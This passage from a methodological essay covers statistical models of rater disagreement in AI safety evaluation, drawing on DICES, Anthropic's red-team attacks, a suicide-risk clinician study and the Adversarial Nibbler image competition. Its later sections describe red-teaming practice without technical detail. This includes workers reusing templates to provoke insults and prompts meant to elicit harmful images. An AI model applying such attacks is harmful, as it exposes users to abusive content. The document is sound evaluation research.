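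Overlap can also mislead if the ratings determine which outputs get a second rater. AKM assumes *exogenous mobility*, meaning that random shocks to wages are unrelated to who works where. This assumption fails if workers leave because of an unusually bad year. Similarly, a safety team might send only flagged outputs to a second reviewer. Suppose two reviewers are equally severe and each has a 50% chance of flagging any of a set of borderline outputs. Among the outputs that both of them judge, the first reviewer has flagged 100% and the second flags 50% on average, so the first looks much harsher. A correctly specified model fitted by maximum likelihood can correct this if the data include the outputs that the first reviewer did not flag, but a comparison on shared outputs alone cannot. A simpler solution is to choose some outputs for a second rating at random.

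### A sparse data set of AI summaries

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish's reanalysis of OpenAI's data shows how little raters can overlap in practice. The ratings measure the quality of summaries, not harm, and severe raters give lower scores. The data contain 6,312 sets of ratings, covering 15 raters, 639 articles and 19 sources, but only 371 summaries, roughly 6% of the total, had ratings from at least two people. For those summaries, the weighted kappa between raters ranged from .31 for coherence to .50 for factual accuracy.

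Scoring different summaries of the same article links raters only if a single model covers several sources and includes an effect for the article. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish count these links, along with those between raters who scored the same summary, when they judge the data sufficiently linked. But they fitted a separate model for each of the 19 sources, and each model contained only one summary per article, so only summaries scored by two or more raters could link the raters in it. Each source had about 20 such summaries on average, and linking 15 raters through pairs requires at least 14. Some of the separate models may therefore have been barely connected or not connected at all, which could help explain why the same rater's estimated severity varied so much between sources.

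The joint model would have used the overlap better, but it could not be estimated because of "identification issues" that the paper does not specify. One possible cause is that every summary belongs to exactly one source. If each summary has its own fixed effect, the analyst can make a source one point better and all its summaries one point worse without changing any prediction. Random effects for summaries remove this ambiguity because their distribution has a mean of zero within each source.

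A model trained with human feedback rose from third to second in the ranking of sources, even under the item response model without rater effects. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish note that the model trained with human feedback had severe raters, including one who mostly used the middle of the scale. They conclude that relying on raw averages might lead a developer to choose a worse system, though they describe the study as a proof of concept.

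Differences in rater severity alone probably do not explain the new order. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, and a severe rater who does this lowers every source's average equally. The changes must come from raters who skipped some summaries, from differences in how raters used the scale, or from comparing estimates across 19 separate models. A joint model with fixed effects for sources and random effects for raters, articles and summaries would eliminate the last possibility.

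## Raters who differ in more than severity

The crossed model gives each rater a single severity, which applies equally to every output. But raters may also differ in how strongly they react to serious harm, what kinds of content they object to and how they use the rating scale. The DICES chatbot ratings are well suited to measuring how much a single severity leaves out, because 60 to 104 people judged each conversation. Homan and colleagues fitted several crossed models to these data, which cover 252 raters, 1,340 conversations and 101,286 rater-conversation pairs.

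### Variance shares in the DICES ratings

For their simplest model, with only rater and conversation effects, Homan and colleagues list standard deviations of 2.439 for conversations and 2.329 for raters in an appendix, and they describe the table's estimates as odds ratios. A standard deviation is not an odds ratio, so they probably exponentiated every estimate before printing it. A companion table lists a correlation of 1.013, which is impossible for a correlation but not for the exponential of one. Taking natural logarithms gives standard deviations of 0.89 and 0.85, and the residual variance of a probit model is 1 by convention:

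| Source | Printed figure | Standard deviation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 2.439 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 32% |
| Raters | 2.329 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 28% |
| Residual | – | 1 | 1 | 40% |

These shares are calculated from the paper's printed figures. Homan and colleagues don't report them, but they are consistent with the rest of the paper. By this calculation, conversations and raters together account for 60% of the variance, and the paper gives 58.8% for the same model. If the printed figures were the standard deviations themselves, the total would be 92%. For the subset of conversations that experts had graded for harm, the same conversion gives 57%, compared with a reported 54.5%.

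*Intersectionality in AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2024), the published version, repeats the 58.8% but omits the standard deviations, so it can't be used to check how the variance divides between raters and conversations. It does support the conversion, because it lists 0.35 for an effect that appears as 1.432 in the earlier appendix, and the natural logarithm of 1.432 is 0.36.

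Raters therefore differ almost as much as conversations do. By these estimates, an average rater has a 17% chance of calling an average conversation unsafe. The chance is 45% for a rater one standard deviation harsher than average and 4% for a rater one standard deviation milder.

Demographics explain little of this spread. When Homan and colleagues added demographics and the phase of data collection, the converted rater variance rose from 0.71 to 0.81. The two models almost certainly used different ratings. The larger model's predictive score, which is a sum over ratings, is 16% closer to zero, about what one would expect from dropping the 44 raters who gave no race or ethnicity. Still, the rise makes it unlikely that the predictors explain variance the simpler model had assigned to raters and conversations. The 28% of variance attributed to the predictors is probably a share of a total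 that excludes the random effects.

*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison by fitting crossed models to eight sets of safety ratings, with and without the raters' age, gender and (where available) ethnicity. Adding these predictors reduced the rater variance by 7.4% in the larger DICES set and by about 5% on average. Cultural zone, a grouping of countries by values measured in an international survey, reduced it by similar amounts. So more than nine tenths of the variance in severity lies between people with the same recorded background. A small panel can therefore match the population on age, gender and ethnicity and still be much too harsh or too mild.

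### What the phase effect can mean

The DICES ratings come from three phases. In phases 1 and 2, two groups of 96 raters from the US and India judged the same 990 conversations, and 13 people belonged to both groups. In phase 3, 104 US raters judged 350 new conversations. After conversion to the latent scale, perceived harm was 0.16 lower in phase 2 and 0.57 higher in phase 3 than in phase 1.

Since phases 1 and 2 used the same conversations, the difference between them must come from the raters or their working conditions. Most of the evidence about this difference probably comes from the 13 people who took part in both phases, because a comparison of the other raters would have a standard error of about 0.14, whereas the published interval implies 0.05. The phase 2 effect may therefore mostly reflect those 13 people giving slightly milder ratings the second time.

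It is less clear whether phase 3 shares any raters with the earlier phases. Aroyo and colleagues say that "a different diverse pool" rated the 350 conversations, and their total of almost 300 raters is consistent with separate sets of 173 and 123 people. Homan and colleagues' counts are harder to reconcile with separate pools. Two groups of 96 with 13 people in common make 179 raters, and another 104 would bring the total to 283, 31 more than the 252 they report. They excluded the same number of raters as unreliable, so the gap may be a bookkeeping error, although the 104 already leaves out the people excluded from phase 3.

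The uncertainty around the phase 3 effect suggests that the same rater numbers did appear in both sets. If the raters and conversations were all different, the effect would have a standard error of about 0.13, but the published interval implies 0.07. Intervals can also be too narrow when the fitting algorithm has not converged. Or both files may have used the same numbers for different people, in which case the model treated those people as one rater. Anyone who merges rating files should check that each rater number has the same age and gender throughout.

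If phase 3 shares no raters with the other phases, it is a separate batch, and its effect combines the harmfulness of the new conversations with the severity of the new raters. The effect also includes a change in the questionnaire. Raters answered 24 safety questions about each of the 990 conversations but only 16 about each of the 350. Since one "unsafe" answer made the overall label unsafe, asking fewer questions should have lowered the phase 3 ratings.

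The two versions of the paper differ on which conversations were worse. The preprint says that phase 3 contains more unsafe content by design, while the 2024 version says that phase 3 conversations are less harmful on average. The rating counts in both versions support the preprint. Phase 3 conversations have 104 ratings each and the others about 66. Conversations that experts graded as extreme average 94 ratings, so most of them must come from phase 3. The counts imply that experts graded about 199 of the 350 phase 3 conversations as extreme, compared with about 67 of the 306 graded conversations from the earlier phases. However, Aroyo and colleagues describe more than 40% of the 350 as benign, which these counts contradict, so someone may have mixed up the two sets of conversations.

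If the counts are right, the difference in expert grades accounts for only about 0.2 of the phase 3 effect of 0.57. The rest could come from harm that the grades miss or from a harsher group of raters.

### Sensitivity to the expert harm grade

Two raters can have the same average severity while one reacts much more strongly to serious harm. A *random slope* allows for this by giving each rater their own response to a predictor. With g_i as the expert harm grade of conversation i, the model becomes:

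perceived harm = r_j + (b + s_j) × g_i + o_i + e_ij

The average slope b describes how much perceived harm rises with the expert grade g_i, and s_j is rater j's deviation from that average. A rater's effective severity is r_j + s_j × g_i, which changes with the grade.

DICES has four grades: benign, debatable, moderate and extreme. Homan and colleagues fitted this model to the graded conversations and reported an average linear slope of 1.592, with a standard deviation between raters of 1.170. If we take logarithms of these figures and assume the software's usual coding of ordered grades, going from benign to extreme raises perceived harm by about 0.62 for the average rater, with a standard deviation of 0.21 between raters. Nearly everyone saw more harm in the extreme conversations, but the increase varied from 0.2 for some raters to 1.0 for others.

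This variation in slopes is real but small next to the differences in severity, which have a standard deviation of 0.88 in the same model. A rater one standard deviation harsher than average perceives more harm in a typical benign conversation than the average rater does in a typical extreme one. The estimates imply a correlation of 0.97 between a rater's effective severity on benign conversations and on extreme ones. If the slopes varied as much as the severities, the correlation would be only about 0.38, and severities learned from mostly harmless outputs would poorly predict how the same people judge dangerous ones.

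Adding the random slopes improved the model's predictive score by 39 points, while letting the effect of race or ethnicity depend on gender, age, education and harm grade improved it by 6. Individual differences in sensitivity therefore improved prediction more than these demographic combinations did, although the share of variance explained hardly changed in either case.

The grades may be partly responsible for the small variation in slopes. They explain only about a sixth of the variance between conversations, so a rater who reacts strongly to what they consider serious may show little extra reaction to what the experts consider serious. The experts were also stricter overall than the crowd. Aroyo and colleagues compared the experts' safety labels for the 350 conversations with the crowd's majority vote and found that they disagreed on 34%. The expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe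 in 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. A stricter expert standard would explain the 30% but not the 4%.

### Group differences that depend on content

Two groups of raters can be about equally harsh on average and still react very differently to particular content. Black raters in DICES perceived 0.13 more harm than White raters overall, with an interval that easily includes zero. That difference would produce a gap of about 4 percentage points on a conversation that divides opinion. In the conversation about "the lynching tree", however, 70% of 23 Black raters and 36% of 25 White raters rated it unsafe. Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, and in groups this small, chance alone would produce such a gap in several of the 350 conversations. But the gap fits the history of racial violence well enough that chance is not the most plausible explanation.

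They also report that the chance of an "unsafe" rating from Indigenous raters rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, whereas for White raters it rose by only 11 points. Part of this contrast arises because the same shift in perceived harm changes a probability more when it is near 50%. If the Indigenous raters had started at 20% and reacted to the grades exactly as White raters did, they would have reached about 39%, and the evidence for the remaining difference comes from ten people.

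Another finding, that South Asian raters reacted especially strongly to phase 3, rests on an even smaller sample. According to the 2024 version, the South Asian category consists of 92 raters in India and 5 in the US. Phase 3 raters were recruited only in the US, so at most five of them were South Asian. The result mainly compares people in India judging one set of conversations with a few people in the US judging another, so it is weak evidence for Homan and colleagues' suggestion that raters of colour are more sensitive to unsafe content.

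Saakyan and colleagues looked for outputs that exactly one cultural group would consider unsafe. They divided countries into four groups by two dimensions of values, and estimated for each output the probability that a majority of each group would call it unsafe. In most of the data sets, about 10% of the outputs were of this kind. The larger DICES set had 130 out of 990. Only the Indian raters would call 107 of these unsafe, and only the US raters would call the other 23 unsafe.

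A uniform difference in severity could produce the 107 conversations, because the harsher group would rate some borderline conversations as harmful when the other group did not. It could not produce the 23, because US raters would have to be harsher about some content. Some of these conversations could be due to chance, since Saakyan and colleagues counted an output even when the estimated probability of this pattern was just over 50%. With a cutoff of 70%, the proportion of outputs counted across the data sets falls from about 10% to about 3%.

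### How raters use the scale

Two raters may perceive the same harm and still give different scores because they draw the lines between categories in different places. A model can allow for this with *rater-specific thresholds*:

P(rating ≤ k) = F(τ_jk − o_i)

Each rater now has their own threshold τ_jk between category k and the next one up. The severity term is redundant because lowering all of a rater's thresholds by the same amount is the same as making that rater harsher. The spacing between thresholds can now also differ between raters. A rater with widely spaced thresholds shows *centrality*, the habit of using only the middle of the scale, while a rater with closely spaced thresholds mostly uses the ends.

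Suppose an ordinary rater has thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 4, and a second rater's thresholds are twice as far apart. With a probit model, their average scores would be:

| Output effect | Ordinary rater | Rater with centrality |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 (mild) | 0.68 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| +1.5 (harmful) | 3.32 | 2.75 |

The second rater looks harsh on mild outputs and lenient on harmful ones. If most outputs are mild, as they are for a well-behaved AI model, a statistical model with one severity per rater will estimate this rater as harsh and adjust all their scores downward, including those for harmful outputs, which were already too low. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish's summary ratings included a rater of this kind.

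With yes/no labels, each rater has only one threshold, and moving it is the same as changing their severity. Centrality can then no longer be distinguished from severity, but it still affects the labels. If an analyst converts the scores in this example to yes/no by counting a 3 or 4 as harmful, the ordinary rater flags the middle output 31% of the time and the rater with centrality flags it 16% of the time, although both give it an average score of 2.

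Ratings alone can't show whether such a rater uses the scale unusually or has an unusual view of harm. Someone who uses the ordinary thresholds but perceives every output as half as far from the average, with half the noise, would give exactly the same scores as the second rater in the table. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need other evidence, such as direct comparisons of pairs of outputs or the raters' explanations.

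The model treats "unsure" in DICES as a level of harm between safe and unsafe, but a rater may choose it because the conversation is confusing or on an unfamiliar topic. Only about 6% of the phase 3 labels were "unsure". If some raters avoid this answer and others use it often, then with shared thresholds the estimated differences in perceived harm will partly reflect this habit.

Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, studied scale use without fitting thresholds. In their main data, members of the public scored AI-generated images from 0 ("not harmful") to 4 ("completely harmful"), and trained raters labelled the same images safe or unsafe under fixed guidelines. They combined ethnicity, age and gender to form groups such as young Latinx men, and calculated two measures for each group.

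One measure tests whether each higher score is a stronger sign of harm. If the trained raters consider 20% of the images with a score of 1 unsafe, they should consider a larger share of those with a score of 2 unsafe, and so on up the scale. The measure rises with these increases and falls when the order reverses. The other measure is essentially the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one.

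Against the trained raters' labels, the Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest results on the first measure but did about as well as other groups on the second. They could tell safe images from unsafe ones, but a higher score from them was a less reliable sign of greater harm. Among East Asian raters, for example, the share of unsafe images did not rise consistently between scores of 1 and 3. An analyst who averages these scores assumes that a 3 indicates more harm than a 2, which is doubtful for this group by the trained raters' standard.

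When Mishra and colleagues replaced the trained raters' labels with the judgments of the other public raters, the results changed, and the groups of Black raters had the lowest results on both measures. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd's collective judgment may miss harm that historically marginalized groups perceive, and that the trained raters' guidelines may cover it better. A safety team would therefore have ranked these groups last if it had screened raters by their agreement with the majority, but not if it had screened them against the guidelines.

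A second data set contains 107,620 online comments rated for toxicity. In it, higher scores from groups for whom religion was important were the weakest sign that other raters considered a comment toxic. Like the image results, this finding compares groups. It does not show how much individuals within a group differ in their use of the scale, which random effects for thresholds would estimate.

### Reactions to single outputs

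Even a model with random slopes and rater-specific thresholds leaves out the rater-by-output interaction. For example, someone whose relative died of an overdose may object to a joke about drugs that other strict raters accept. This reaction is stable, because the same person would probably object again next month. Splitting the leftover term into a stable interaction and momentary noise gives:

e_ijt = (ro)_ij + ε_ijt

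The index t counts the occasions on which rater j judges output i. If no rater judges the same output twice, the two terms always occur together, so an analyst working with numerical scores can estimate only the sum of their variances.

With yes/no labels or the three DICES categories, the analyst cannot estimate even the sum of the interaction and noise variances. The DICES model fixes the residual variance at 1, whether the residual is momentary noise, stable reactions or a mixture. Suppose half of that variance were interaction, leaving a noise variance of 0.5. Adding the interaction to the model would reset the noise variance to 1 and double the other variances, so the rater variance would be 1.43 instead of 0.71 and the interaction variance would be 1. Both models would fit the ratings equally well, and the rater share of the variance would be 28% in each.

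Software may still print an estimate of the interaction variance. In a probit model with one rating per pair, the ratings contain no information about this variance, so the estimate depends entirely on the starting values or the Bayesian prior. In a logit model, the ratings contain some information, because adding a normal interaction to logistic noise slightly changes the shape of the curve. But the estimate then depends on the noise being exactly logistic, and there is no reason to believe it is.

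Asking people to judge some outputs a second time solves the problem. The table uses the DICES variances and assumes, for simplicity, that raters call half the conversations unsafe:

| Two ratings of the same conversation | Correlation on the latent scale | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| By different raters | 0.32 | 60% |
| By the same rater, if the residual is all noise | 0.60 | 71% |
| By the same rater, if half of it is interaction | 0.80 | 80% |
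| By the same rater, if it is all interaction | 1.00 | 100% |

A few hundred repeated ratings, spread over many raters and conversations, would be enough to distinguish 71% from 80%. The gap before each repeat should be long enough for raters to forget their first answer. Otherwise they may give the same answer from memory, which would make noise look like a stable reaction.

When the data include repeat ratings, the model should include the interaction between rater and output. Suppose three raters score 200 outputs twice each on a numerical scale, and the interaction variance is 0.5. An ordinary linear model without the interaction would overestimate the output variance by about 0.10. The three raters' average reaction to an output recurs in the second round, so the model counts part of it as output variance. With one rating per rater-output pair, the linear model doesn't have this bias,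 because the whole interaction goes into the residual.

Some of the interaction can be estimated without repeat ratings. Each rater sees many outputs on the same topic, so the analyst can add a random effect for each combination of rater and topic. The random slopes for harm grade work the same way. The part of the interaction that no recorded feature of the output predicts stays in the residual. Homan and colleagues add each rater's effect to each conversation's effect, with no interaction except the slopes for harm grade, and acknowledge that they did not explore more complex relationships between the two.

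The existing ratings in DICES are consistent with the 40% residual being all noise or all interaction, and the difference affects how to interpret disagreement. If it were all noise, raters would often contradict themselves, and better instructions or more careful work might help. Pure interaction would mean that raters are perfectly consistent but hold different views about particular conversations.

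### Error or legitimate disagreement

Researchers disagree about what to do with the variance between raters. Some, including Linacre and colleagues as well as Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, treat it as measurement error and adjust for it. Others have tried to give less weight to labels from raters who often disagree with the rest.

Aroyo and colleagues avoid assuming that bias should by default "be mitigated or removed", because differences within a population may matter for how well an AI model works in practice. Mishra and colleagues object to models that place all raters on a common scale, "reducing pluralistic variations to misfit or residual error". The objection is fair for a model with a single severity per rater, which can only treat a minority's view of a particular output as residual error. It also applies in part to their own framework, which lets each rater perceive harm differently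 but assumes that each output has one underlying severity that raises everyone's perception of harm. The framework therefore cannot represent two people who rank the same outputs in opposite orders.

The two positions lead to different reports from the same fitted model. For example, an average rater might have a 50% chance of calling a DICES conversation unsafe. If severity is error, the report should give 50% as the adjusted score and leave out the variation among raters. If severity reflects a legitimate view, the report should add that the chance is 20% for a rater one standard deviation milder than average and 80% for a rater one standard deviation harsher. A company could learn from the second report that a substantial part of the public would object strongly, which the adjusted score doesn't show.

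The positions disagree less than they seem to when the goal is to compare AI models. If harsh raters judge more of one model's outputs, the comparison is unfair even if every harsh rating is sincere and reasonable. Adjusting for severity corrects this without discarding anyone's opinion, as long as each rater is equally severe on all outputs. When raters disagree about particular content, the adjusted score is an average over the views in the pool, and a group that makes up 5% of the pool has little influence on it, however serious the harm to that group.

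Saakyan and colleagues therefore recommend recruiting raters from different cultural groups. A team could go further and treat an output as unsafe if a majority of any group objects. That rule protects minorities, but it raises the measured rate of harm whenever the team adds another group, partly because a majority of a small group will sometimes object by chance. Rates for different AI models would be comparable only if the same groups, of similar sizes, had judged each model.

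Both positions require deciding which ratings are careless. Homan and colleagues excluded raters after checking for unusual speed, repeated identical answers and an unusually high rate of disagreement with others. They inspected each case by hand before removing anyone, but this process can still exclude sincere raters. By the estimates above, a rater two standard deviations milder than average would call only about 2% of conversations unsafe, so their answers would look much like those of someone who hadn't read the conversations. Removing such raters lowers the estimated rater variance, so the 28% share describes the people who passed the check. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere disagreement from rater error, poor task design and unclear conversations needs more work.

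The purpose of the ratings can settle part of the dispute. Mishra and colleagues distinguish trained raters, who apply prescribed guidelines, from members of the public, who express their own views. If the ratings are meant to show whether an output breaks a written policy, two trained raters who disagree cannot both be right unless the policy is ambiguous, so it makes sense to treat their differences as error. If the ratings are meant to show how people will react to an AI model, the disagreement is part of the answer, and the team should report the spread between raters and any large differences between groups alongside the average.

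## Red teamers who rate their own attacks

In some projects, the people who attack an AI model also rate the outputs they provoke. If one attacker's ratings average 3 on a scale from 0 to 4 while everyone else's average 1, that attacker may be a harsh judge, may be good at provoking harmful outputs, or may have received worse outputs for reasons beyond their control, such as being assigned a less safe model.

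A statistical model of these ratings needs separate terms for attacking and judging. Suppose rater k judges output i, which attacker j provoked from AI model l. On the latent scale:

perceived harm = a_j + r_k + m_l + o_i + e_ik

Here a_j is *attacker skill*, the tendency to provoke more harmful outputs than other attackers would from the same AI model. It covers the choice of topic as well as technique. As before, r_k is the rater's severity and m_l the effect of the AI model, while o_i now stands for whatever else makes this output more or less harmful. If attackers rate only their own outputs, k always equals j:

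perceived harm = (a_j + r_j) + m_l + o_i + e_ij

Making attacker j one point more skilled and one point less severe leaves every predicted rating unchanged, so the ratings determine only the sum of the two effects. The variance of this sum is:

Var(a_j + r_j) = σ_a² + σ_r² + 2σ_ar

The last term contains the covariance between skill and severity. An estimated variance of 1.2 could mean that attackers differ only in skill or only in severity. It could also be the sum of uncorrelated variances of 0.5 and 0.7. If more skilled attackers tend to rate the same output as less harmful, it could come from two variances of 1.2 with a correlation of −0.5. Collecting more self-ratings makes the estimate of the total more precise, but it can't separate the contributions of skill, severity and their covariance.

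### The Anthropic attacks

Between November 2021 and June 2022, 324 workers attacked Anthropic's models and rated their own success. By their ratings, about 35% of the attacks succeeded. The 50 or so most prolific workers averaged more than 600 attacks each, while the other 274 averaged fewer than 30. Because workers differ and their workloads were this unequal, the 35% is at best as precise as an average over 77 equally busy workers.

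Some workers reused a single template, asking for an insulting term for one group after another. Ganguli and colleagues point out that crowdworkers have an incentive to do this because they earn more by finishing more tasks. A high average rating from such a worker may reflect a good template rather than a general ability to break AI models.

To check whether differences between workers distorted their results, Ganguli and colleagues fitted a linear mixed model with a random intercept for each worker. The fixed effects were the AI model's size, its safety intervention, the interaction of these two, the crowdwork platform and an automated score for how harmful the worker's written plan was. They fitted the mixed model separately to the self-ratings and to an automated *harmlessness score* for the worst reply in each conversation. The main differences between AI models remained in both fits.

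The worker intercept is the sum of skill and severity when the model is fitted to self-ratings, but it mostly reflects skill when the model is fitted to the harmlessness score, because one automated judge scores everybody. The latter intercept leaves out any skill in choosing a more harmful plan, since the model adjusts for the plan's harmfulness. Ganguli and colleagues' plot of worker effectiveness uses the automated score and shows that some workers are clearly more effective than others.

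Anthropic trained the automated judge on the workers' own choices of the more harmful reply in each pair. A worker's severity applies equally to both replies, so it cancels out of the choice. The score may still reflect the workers' shared views about which kinds of reply are worse, with the most prolific workers having the most influence.

Ganguli and colleagues also refitted the model using each measure to predict the other. When the harmlessness score predicts the self-rating, a worker's intercept measures how much success they report compared with other workers whose conversations got the same score. This intercept approximates rater severity, although it still partly reflects the worker's skill because the score is noisy. The paper reports that the main results did not change, but it does not report how much these intercepts varied. Other researchers could calculate that variation from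 the public data, which include both measures and an anonymous number for each worker.

### What random assignment protects

Ganguli and colleagues randomly assigned workers to AI models and did not tell them which model they were attacking, so harsh judges and skilled attackers should not have concentrated on any one AI model. Comparing AI models fairly doesn't require separating a worker's skill from their severity. If the same worker attacks two AI models, the sum a_j + r_j is the same for both and cancels out of the difference.

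This protection is much weaker if each worker attacks only one AI model. Suppose a_j + r_j has a variance of 1.2 and 50 busy workers are divided among 12 AI models, about four to each. The average of this sum then differs between AI models with a standard deviation of about 0.5, no matter how many attacks the workers make. The paper does not state how often a worker received a new assignment, but the worker IDs in the public data would show it.

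Random assignment can also only balance workers across AI models that were available at the same time. Two of the four model types used a scoring model that Anthropic trained on attacks against an earlier type, so some of those attacks must have come before the newer models existed. Comparisons between older and newer models therefore rely on the worker intercepts, which help only if the same workers attacked both and did not become more skilled or harder to shock in between.

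Even with random assignment, the 35% figure would change with a harsher group of workers, and a ranking of workers by self-rated success would depend partly on how harshly each worker rates. Differences between raters can also bias comparisons between types of attack, because workers chose their own topics. Requests for help with lying or cheating succeeded relatively often, but people who choose such topics may also judge success differently from people who ask for violent material.

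Even for comparing AI models, the two measures did not fully agree. By the harmlessness score, models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, but the self-ratings showed no clear trend with size. Anthropic had trained these models to maximize harmlessness scores of this kind, so a better score is weaker evidence of safety for them than for a plain language model. The self-ratings do not have this problem, so they are worth keeping for comparing AI models even though they are useless for comparing attackers.

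### Clinicians who judged replies to their own prompts

In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) used the same arrangement with a much more controlled task. They wrote 35 statements for five fictional clients. Each client disclosed seven risk factors for suicide, one at a time. Forty-three clinicians, three of them trainees, paraphrased the statements in the client's voice and sent them to an open model, OLMo-2-32b. Each clinician marked whether the replies to their own prompts acknowledged the risk, expressed empathy, encouraged the client to seek support, named a specific resource such as a crisis line, and invited further talk. The clinicians coded 829 replies.

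For each of the five codes, Judd and colleagues fitted a logit model with crossed random effects for participants and statements, and fixed effects for the risk factor and the turn of the conversation. Nearly every reply expressed empathy and encouraged the client to seek support, so the estimates for these two codes are unreliable. With the usual residual variance of 3.29, the other three give these variances and shares:

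| Code | Participants | Statements | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the risk | 1.99 (37%) | 0.05 (1%) | 3.29 (62%) |
| Names a specific resource | 0.65 (14%) | 0.68 (15%) | 3.29 (71%) |
| Invites further talk | 2.01 (34%) | 0.65 (11%) | 3.29 (55%) |

Judd and colleagues observe that most of the variation lies between participants and not between statements. That is true of acknowledging risk and inviting further talk, but not of naming a resource. The statement variances are also small partly because the risk-factor terms have already absorbed the differences between one risk factor and another. The published coefficients for the seven risk factors have a variance of about 0.8 for acknowledging risk and 2.1 for naming a resource, although estimation error inflates both figures a little. Counting this as variation between statements changes the shares considerably:

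| Code | Participants | Statements, including risk factors | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the risk | 32% | 14% | 54% |
| Names a specific resource | 10% | 41% | 49% |

Whether a clinician marked a specific resource as present therefore depended about four times as much on what the client disclosed as on who the clinician was.

The participant effect combines several influences. Judd and colleagues list how clinicians interpreted the instructions for writing prompts, how they phrased the prompts, the wording of the replies they received, whether those replies actually contained the coded element more often, and how they interpreted the coding instructions. Only the last is rater severity (here, a readiness to mark a code as present). Judd and colleagues expect it to be the main influence because every clinician followed the same guided procedure. The instructions also told clinicians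 not to adjust their prompts to the AI model's replies, so skill could affect the results less than it would in a live attack.

Two patterns in the results support this expectation. Judd and colleagues reanalyzed data from an earlier study in which several clinicians applied the same codes to the same replies, and found a kappa of 0.64 for acknowledging risk and 0.82 for naming a specific resource. The participant variance is three times as large for acknowledging risk, the code on which clinicians agreed less. If differences in phrasing caused most of the participant variance, it should be largest for naming a resource, the code that depended most on what the prompt disclosed, but it is smallest for that code. Neither pattern is conclusive, because a clinician's phrasing could influence one code and not another.

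Judd and colleagues warn that if the coding depends mainly on a participant-by-statement interaction, that interaction may confound the large participant effect. They therefore leave the variances out of the main text and treat them as a direction for future work. The interaction is a real concern, but it probably can't explain a participant variance of 1.99. If a clinician's reactions to different statements are independent, they mostly go into the residual. They can look like a participant effect only if they carry over from one statement to another, for example when a clinician codes all disclosures of self-injury strictly. A clinician who worked through three clients saw three statements for each risk factor, so only 2 of the other 20 replies shared a risk factor with any given reply. An interaction with a variance of 1 would therefore add only about 0.1 to the participant variance.

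As with the Anthropic attacks, comparisons within a person are safer than comparisons between people. Judd and colleagues' main finding is that OLMo became less likely to invite further talk as a conversation went on. Each clinician coded both early and late replies, so neither severity nor prompting style can produce this trend by itself. But clinicians always coded the replies in order. If they became less willing to count a stock phrase as an invitation after seeing it several times, OLMo would appear to invite further talk less often even if its replies had not changed. Other clinicians could test this by coding the same replies in random order.

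### Independent ratings for a sample of attacks

The most direct remedy is to have other people rate some of the attacks. The difference between an attacker's own rating of an output and the average of several independent ratings does not depend on how harmful the output is. The average of these differences across the attacker's outputs measures how severely the attacker rates compared with the independent raters.

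Ganguli and colleagues' follow-up study had the right structure for this, because three reviewers rated each of 1,000 attacks drawn at random from those on two of the AI models. If these attacks were spread among workers in the same proportions as in the whole data set, each of the 50 busiest workers had about 16 attacks in the sample. If the same three reviewers rated everything and the residual variance is 1, that is enough to estimate a worker's severity with a standard error of about 0.29. Severities with a variance of 0.7 would have a standard deviation of 0.84, so the harshest and mildest workers would stand out. The reviewers' ratings would also give a direct estimate of each worker's skill. If the variance between one attacker's outputs is 0.8, the standard error of the skill estimate would be about 0.27, and adding the worker's 600 or so self-ratings would reduce it only to about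 0.22.

However, Ganguli and colleagues used the reviews to measure agreement, not severity. Agreement rose modestly when they left out the attacker, so attackers may apply a somewhat different standard from reviewers. Kappa, the agreement statistic, does not show whether that standard is higher or lower. The public data's documentation lists the reviewers' topic tags but not their success ratings, so outsiders cannot use the data to find out.

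People may also judge their own attacks differently from other people's. An attacker knows what they were trying to achieve and may want to have succeeded. The model can include an *authorship shift*, an amount added whenever the rater is also the attacker. If attackers rate only their own outputs, we can use the independent ratings to estimate the sum of a person's severity and authorship shift, but not how that person would rate someone else's outputs.

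*Adversarial Nibbler* (2024) shows how far attackers and independent raters can differ. In this public competition, people tried to make image generators produce harmful pictures from innocent-looking prompts. The 88 people who submitted images labelled the type of harm themselves. For each of the 1,518 submissions, five raters from a pool of 14 professionals then answered the same questions.

| Type of harm | Labelled by the attacker | By at least 1 of 5 raters | By at least 3 of 5 raters |
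|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 821 | 828 | 769 |
| Violent or graphic | 322 | 386 | 214 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 150 | 3 |

Attackers and raters found similar numbers of sexually explicit images, but attackers labelled at least 257 images as stereotyped without support from any of the five raters. A single severity for each attacker cannot describe a gap that depends on the type of harm. The attackers were not necessarily wrong. *Adversarial Nibbler* suggests that personal background influences what people see as a stereotype, and acknowledges that its raters were probably less diverse than the participants. Attackers also saw up to 12 images for each prompt, so an attacker who saw 12 male doctors would have evidence of a stereotype that a rater who saw only one of those images would not.

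Selection can also hide severity. Participants in the competition submitted only images they considered harmful, so their own verdicts on the submissions hardly vary. The raters' verdicts on the submissions don't measure skill cleanly either, because a participant with a low threshold for harm submits more images, has a smaller share of them confirmed, and so looks unskilled. To measure skill, the raters would need to judge a random sample of everything each participant tried. One participant tried about 7,161 prompts and submitted 566 images, more than a third of the data set.

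Some recent projects assign attacking and rating to different people from the start, as Ford and colleagues did in their second phase. In its ARIA 0.1 pilot, NIST (2025) had red teamers try to make AI applications reveal television spoilers, ignore dietary restrictions or give false travel information. The red teamers reported how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked, while separate annotators judged the dialogues.

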